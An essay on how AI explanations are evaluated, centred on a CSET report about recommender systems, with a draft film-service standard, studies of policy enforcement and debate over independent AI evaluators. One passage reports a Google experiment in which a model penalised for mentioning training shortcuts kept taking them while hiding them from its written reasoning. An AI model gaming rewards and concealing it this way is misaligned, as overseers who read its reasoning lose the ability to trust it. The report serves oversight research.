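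Despite this result, a survey that asks whether explanations helped people may carry some information. Two of the three statements behind the satisfaction rating asked whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it, and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. A second rating asked whether the explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. The researchers could not establish that the groups differed on this rating (p = 0.091) or that they were the same. However, people who gave higher marks on it made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32), whereas satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to errors (−0.07). This correlation could also arise if people credit the explanations simply because they feel they are doing well.

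How much people can check for themselves probably also matters. In an image classification experiment by Nourani and colleagues, also cited by Shymanski and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heatmaps did lead to different levels of confidence. People can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a photograph, but Ana has no comparable way to catch a false label.

### False explanations that people believe

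The best argument for technical tests is that they can show whether an explanation is false. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that the problem was her short employment history, when the model had based its score on her debts. She keeps the same job for another year, applies again and is refused again. A forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict the model's output from the explanation, would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the explanation was false or just hard to use. To find out, the lender needs a technical test that compares the stated reason with what the model scored.

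Experiments support the worry. In studies that Baer and colleagues review, wrong explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In another study, on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards on their own. In some experiments explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, while in others nonsensical explanations lowered it.

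People don't always need a faithful explanation. Ana can choose a film well without knowing why the service picked it, but the lender's applicant does need one, because she has to know what to change. A faithful explanation can also mislead people if the model is bad. Baer and colleagues point out that their imaginary AI always followed the right rule, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. A real model may have learned an irrelevant pattern, and people given a faithful explanation of that pattern would learn something false about the world unless they recognized the flaw.

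Technical tests can also give conflicting results. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, examined six systems that explain recommendations in sentences, using Amazon reviews from five product categories, including toys and phones. They had a language model break each review into single claims, such as that a sweater has a cute design or that its material feels cheap, and compared the systems' explanations with those claims in two ways.

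The explanations scored high on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1. But when Kabongo and Guigue checked each claim in the explanations, the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of them, depending on the system and the product category. A sentence praising the sweater's soft material could closely resemble the customer's review and still be wrong about the material.

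An unsupported claim may still be true, since customers mention only about five things per review. A separate measure therefore subtracted contradictions from support. XRec, the only one of the six systems built on a large language model, had the highest share of supported claims in four of the five categories but the worst score on the second measure in all five. Kabongo and Guigue say the measures disagree because one compares each claim with the whole reference text and the other compares claims in pairs. A research team could therefore have called XRec the best or the worst of the six, depending on which measure it chose.

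XRec uses Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and newer models may invent less. But even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is faithful, because the reference is still customers' reviews. Kabongo and Guigue did not test the explanations on users either. Their result is about which technical test to trust, and passing the similarity test shows very little about an explanation.

### Beyond recommenders

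CSET's exact percentages probably don't apply to research on other kinds of AI, since they depend on one literature and one way of sorting it. The gap between technical scores and human understanding seems more general. Baer and colleagues found it in an experiment using curves, and Shymanski and colleagues found a similar weakness in satisfaction ratings in an experiment about pensions. Neither experiment involved recommending a product or a film.

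Testing with people may be even harder for systems other than film recommenders. Almost any adult could use a film recommender, so a panel recruited online at least consists of possible users. Suh and colleagues found many papers that recruited college students to evaluate explanations. They object that researchers learn little from students when the intended users are doctors, pilots or security experts. However, an expert may notice a false explanation that Ana would accept.

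Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise the same problem, because people read that reasoning as an explanation of the answer. Google reported an example alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which announced its safety work on that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a model was penalized for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade in training without doing the task as intended. The penalty affected the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

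Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google's researchers could tell it wasn't because they compared the reasoning with the solutions. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

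## What the report asks of policymakers and what would make it work

CSET recommends that policymakers devote resources to standards for evaluating AI safety, and that they help build a workforce able to judge how well such tests work "in different contexts". The recommendations do not specify who should write the standards, which tests they should contain, or whether anyone should have to follow them.

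Policymakers often name explainability as something responsible AI should have, but researchers describe it in several ways and mostly test whether a system meets their own specification. Developers may copy those tests. Suppose a government requires film services to make their recommendations "explainable". Ana's service decides that this means giving a reason, attaches "Because you like heist films", publishes three examples and complies. A competitor spends a year making its explanations faithful and also complies. The rule gives the government no way to tell the two apart, and Ana gains nothing from it. CSET concludes more cautiously that policies "may not be effective" if researchers understand and measure explainability differently.

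CSET's caveat about other research areas matters because CSET studied explainability in papers on recommenders but recommends standards for AI safety evaluations in general. Its caveat about how much researchers influence developers also affects the argument. If developers ignored the papers and tested thoroughly on their customers anyway, weak tests in the papers would do little damage to policy.

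Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, provide some evidence on both. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three such conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study, so the imbalance is not peculiar to recommenders. (The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the shares are approximate.)

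They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Only four had run a user study, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. When asked why they chose their method, 16 mentioned its popularity and ten mentioned its research backing. The projects evaluated explanations much like the papers did, but the survey can't show that the papers caused this, and some of the 34 write such papers themselves.

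### What a standard would have to specify

A usable standard would state what the explanations are for, who will read them, what evidence of both correctness and effectiveness the developer must produce, and how good the results must be. Here is a possible standard for a film service, with invented numbers.

| Part | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Aim | A subscriber can tell from the explanation what most influenced the recommendation |
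| Audience | Adult subscribers without technical training, including those who joined in the past month |
| Evidence of correctness | For 1,000 recommendations drawn at random, engineers remove each influence on the score in turn and record which removal lowers it most |
| Evidence of effectiveness | 400 randomly chosen subscribers study ten past recommendations, half of them with explanations and half without. Each then predicts which of two new films the service will rank higher, knowing both films' genres and their popularity among similar subscribers |
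| Pass mark | Explanations name the largest influence in at least 95% of the 1,000 cases. Subscribers who had explanations are right at least ten percentage points more often, and the 95% confidence interval for that gain lies above zero |

Ana's label satisfies a duty merely to "be explainable" but fails the draft, because it names the smaller influence on the score. The service could switch to a true label, "Subscribers with histories like yours finished this film", but it would still have to show that people can use it. Suppose it tests two groups of 200 subscribers, and 66% of those with explanations predict correctly, against 52% of those without. The gain is 14 points, with a confidence interval from about 4.5 to 23.5, and the service passes. With 50 subscribers in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −5 to 33, and the service would fail. A standard that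 required a ten-point gain without mentioning uncertainty would let a service pass on a lucky result from a small panel.

The rule-maker has to choose what the explanations are for, or a service could settle for getting subscribers to press play. The choice also affects which evidence matters. If the explanations were meant to help Ana pick films she enjoys, her ratings before and after watching would be more useful to a regulator than her predictions.

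The pass marks are harder to justify. Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves does not provide any for film labels. A regulator would have to set the marks partly by judgment and revise them later. It would probably not do this for film labels, where a bad explanation wastes someone's evening. The expense is easier to defend for credit or medicine.

### What existing guidance supplies

Parts of such a standard already exist. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four principles:

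- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience understands the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough.

Ana's label satisfies the explanation principle, which sets no standard of quality, and most subscribers would find it meaningful, but it fails on accuracy. Keeping meaningfulness and accuracy separate stops a service from offering a clear reason in place of a true one. The draft requirement lacks anything like the knowledge limits principle and should add it. A service should tell a new subscriber who has watched only two films that its recommendations are guesses.

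The principles lack a way to tell when a developer has met them. Phillips and colleagues wrote that work on measuring meaningfulness was ongoing and that researchers were still developing metrics for explanation accuracy. They also wanted the accuracy metrics to be flexible, because a complete account of a system can confuse people who would be helped by a short one.

In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on experiment designs that other teams could reuse. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) describes the outcome. Two participants described problems with current evaluations. Timo Speith had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers proposed to evaluate, and Nava Tintarev pointed out that researchers in the field rarely replicate studies. With common designs, a regulator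 could compare two services without first working out how their experiments differed.

The group recommends measuring understanding twice. Participants first rate how well they understand the system and how confident they are, then do tasks that test their understanding. Comparing the two would expose a label that leaves subscribers confident but wrong. The group also advises analysing each question separately, because a total score can hide a question that nearly everyone gets wrong. These methods would improve the effectiveness part of a standard, but they would not settle which criteria matter most for a given system. Stumpf and colleagues say that a developer can rarely do well on all of them at once.

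Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers. A paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a concrete use, and test the explanations on users in the intended setting. For example, "Our labels are explainable" fails the second requirement because no result could contradict it, while "Our labels name the largest influence 95% of the time" meets it.

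They also suggest a way to make testing cheaper. Researchers would first check whether an automated score predicts how well people do on a particular task. If it does, they could use the score between user studies, which would be practical for an engineer who changes the explainer every week.

The checklist is written for researchers and reviewers, and companies have no obligation to use it. A paper could also satisfy every item while reporting a benefit too small to matter. People do seem to want something like it, since 15 of the 34 surveyed said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only three gave regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations, so legal requirements were not a major reason for this work.

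### Whether written rules improve explanations

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested what developers do when a policy requires them to explain a system to its users. The 194 participants were graduate students, most with data science experience. They worked on an AI tool that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each student had about eight hours to write a general account of the tool and an explanation of a single diagnosis.

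In one semester, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Three versions were a single sentence requiring plain-language documentation and clear explanations, and the other three added a detailed list. Within each set, one version gave human-AI collaboration as the policy's purpose, one gave the dignity of individuals, and one gave no purpose. Students' grades did not depend on compliance. Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference, and students seldom named the organization responsible for the tool, although every version required it.

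The next semester, all 70 students received the detailed list, and this time their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers counted. Even so, only 20% of students said which personal data the tool had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

The explanations were barely easier to understand with enforcement. Nahar and colleagues judged that about 88% of the explanations for patients written without enforcement required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 86% of those written with it. One student printed a list of numbers giving the influence of each pixel in the top row of the photograph. Only four explanations for patients met the eighth-grade reading level that the detailed policy required. A few students wrote something useful. One told the patient what the scan showed and what the disease does, and added, "Please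 seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist."

Nahar and colleagues conclude that policy, even with enforcement, is not enough to produce good explanations, and that developers also need training, tools or other support. They advise policymakers to suggest concrete methods, such as user interviews and controlled experiments, and to make clear what counts as adequate evidence.

The experiments have weaknesses. The students did not have the access to doctors and patients that a medical device company would have. Enforcement changed between semesters, but the second group was also told who its readers would be. The researchers had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, but they judged the explanations themselves instead of trying them on patients.

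The results are still evidence against relying on either a bare duty to explain or a long list of duties. They are less informative about a standard like the draft for film services, because the detailed policy asked for evidence that the documentation was effective but did not specify a test or a pass mark, and the students had no users to test on. Nobody has yet shown that a more specific rule would do better.

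### Whether standards would come too early

A specific rule also has risks. If the pass mark is 95%, a service has reason to reach 95% and stop there, whether or not its subscribers understand the explanations. Researchers could also abandon a test within three years of a government writing it into law. Even choosing a test can be hard. One of Kabongo and Guigue's two measures ranked a system best of six and the other ranked it worst, and a legislator would have had little basis for choosing between the measures.

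Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar worry about the much larger danger that people might lose control of advanced AI. Cotra supports outside evaluation but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Explainability is easier to test, because researchers can at least observe whether people correctly predict a system's output.

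Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that researchers should keep inventing methods and let agreement emerge, as it did in deep learning, where working systems came before the theory. They reply that explainability lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had, since anyone could see predictions improve. If they are right, waiting will not produce agreement, and standards for measurement are worth having even while the methods keep changing.

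Lawmakers can reduce the risk by putting only lasting requirements into law. A law could state the aim, the audience and the kinds of evidence, and leave the tests and pass marks to a technical standard that experts revise every few years. The standard could then set different tasks for film viewers and radiologists. This flexibility also lets developers pick whichever test they pass, so the standard should require them to name the test before they run it.

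Fitting a rule to one context can also make it too narrow. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, cites the law as apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

### Who can judge an evaluation

Developers are poor judges of their own compliance. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, students often claimed to have met requirements that they plainly had not. Trained outsiders can be more consistent. Two raters who applied the researchers' written criteria to 40 of the students' explanations agreed almost perfectly.

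Judging whether a test was good takes more skill than applying criteria. Suppose Ana's service reports its 14-point gain. One assessor compares it with the pass mark and approves. Another asks to see the pairs of films and finds that in every pair, most similar subscribers had finished one film and hardly any had finished the other, so the test was too easy to show much.

A sound test can also be wrong for a new setting, which is why CSET's phrase "in different contexts" matters. If a regulator used the film test for the eye-screening tool, nurses might predict the tool's output perfectly and still miss its mistakes, which patients need them to catch.

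The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the work of checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Demand for that work then grew quickly. Under a White House accord of September 29, 2026, AI developers are to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The accord does leave these questions open, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements.

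California has begun to fill this gap. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organizations and the other creating a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

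Most of this activity concerns the dangers of the most powerful models, but much the same conditions, including independence, would apply to someone judging an explainability claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they picked, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

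Evaluators also need access to the systems they test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. The company's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. An assessor who could see only Ana's screen could not check whether the label is true.

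Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, and argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Testing explainability also requires skill in designing experiments with people. An engineer who can measure exactly how far a score falls may never have recruited a representative panel or written a neutral question. If a registry certified evaluators without recording which of these skills they had, it would not help a regulator find someone to check both halves of the draft requirement.
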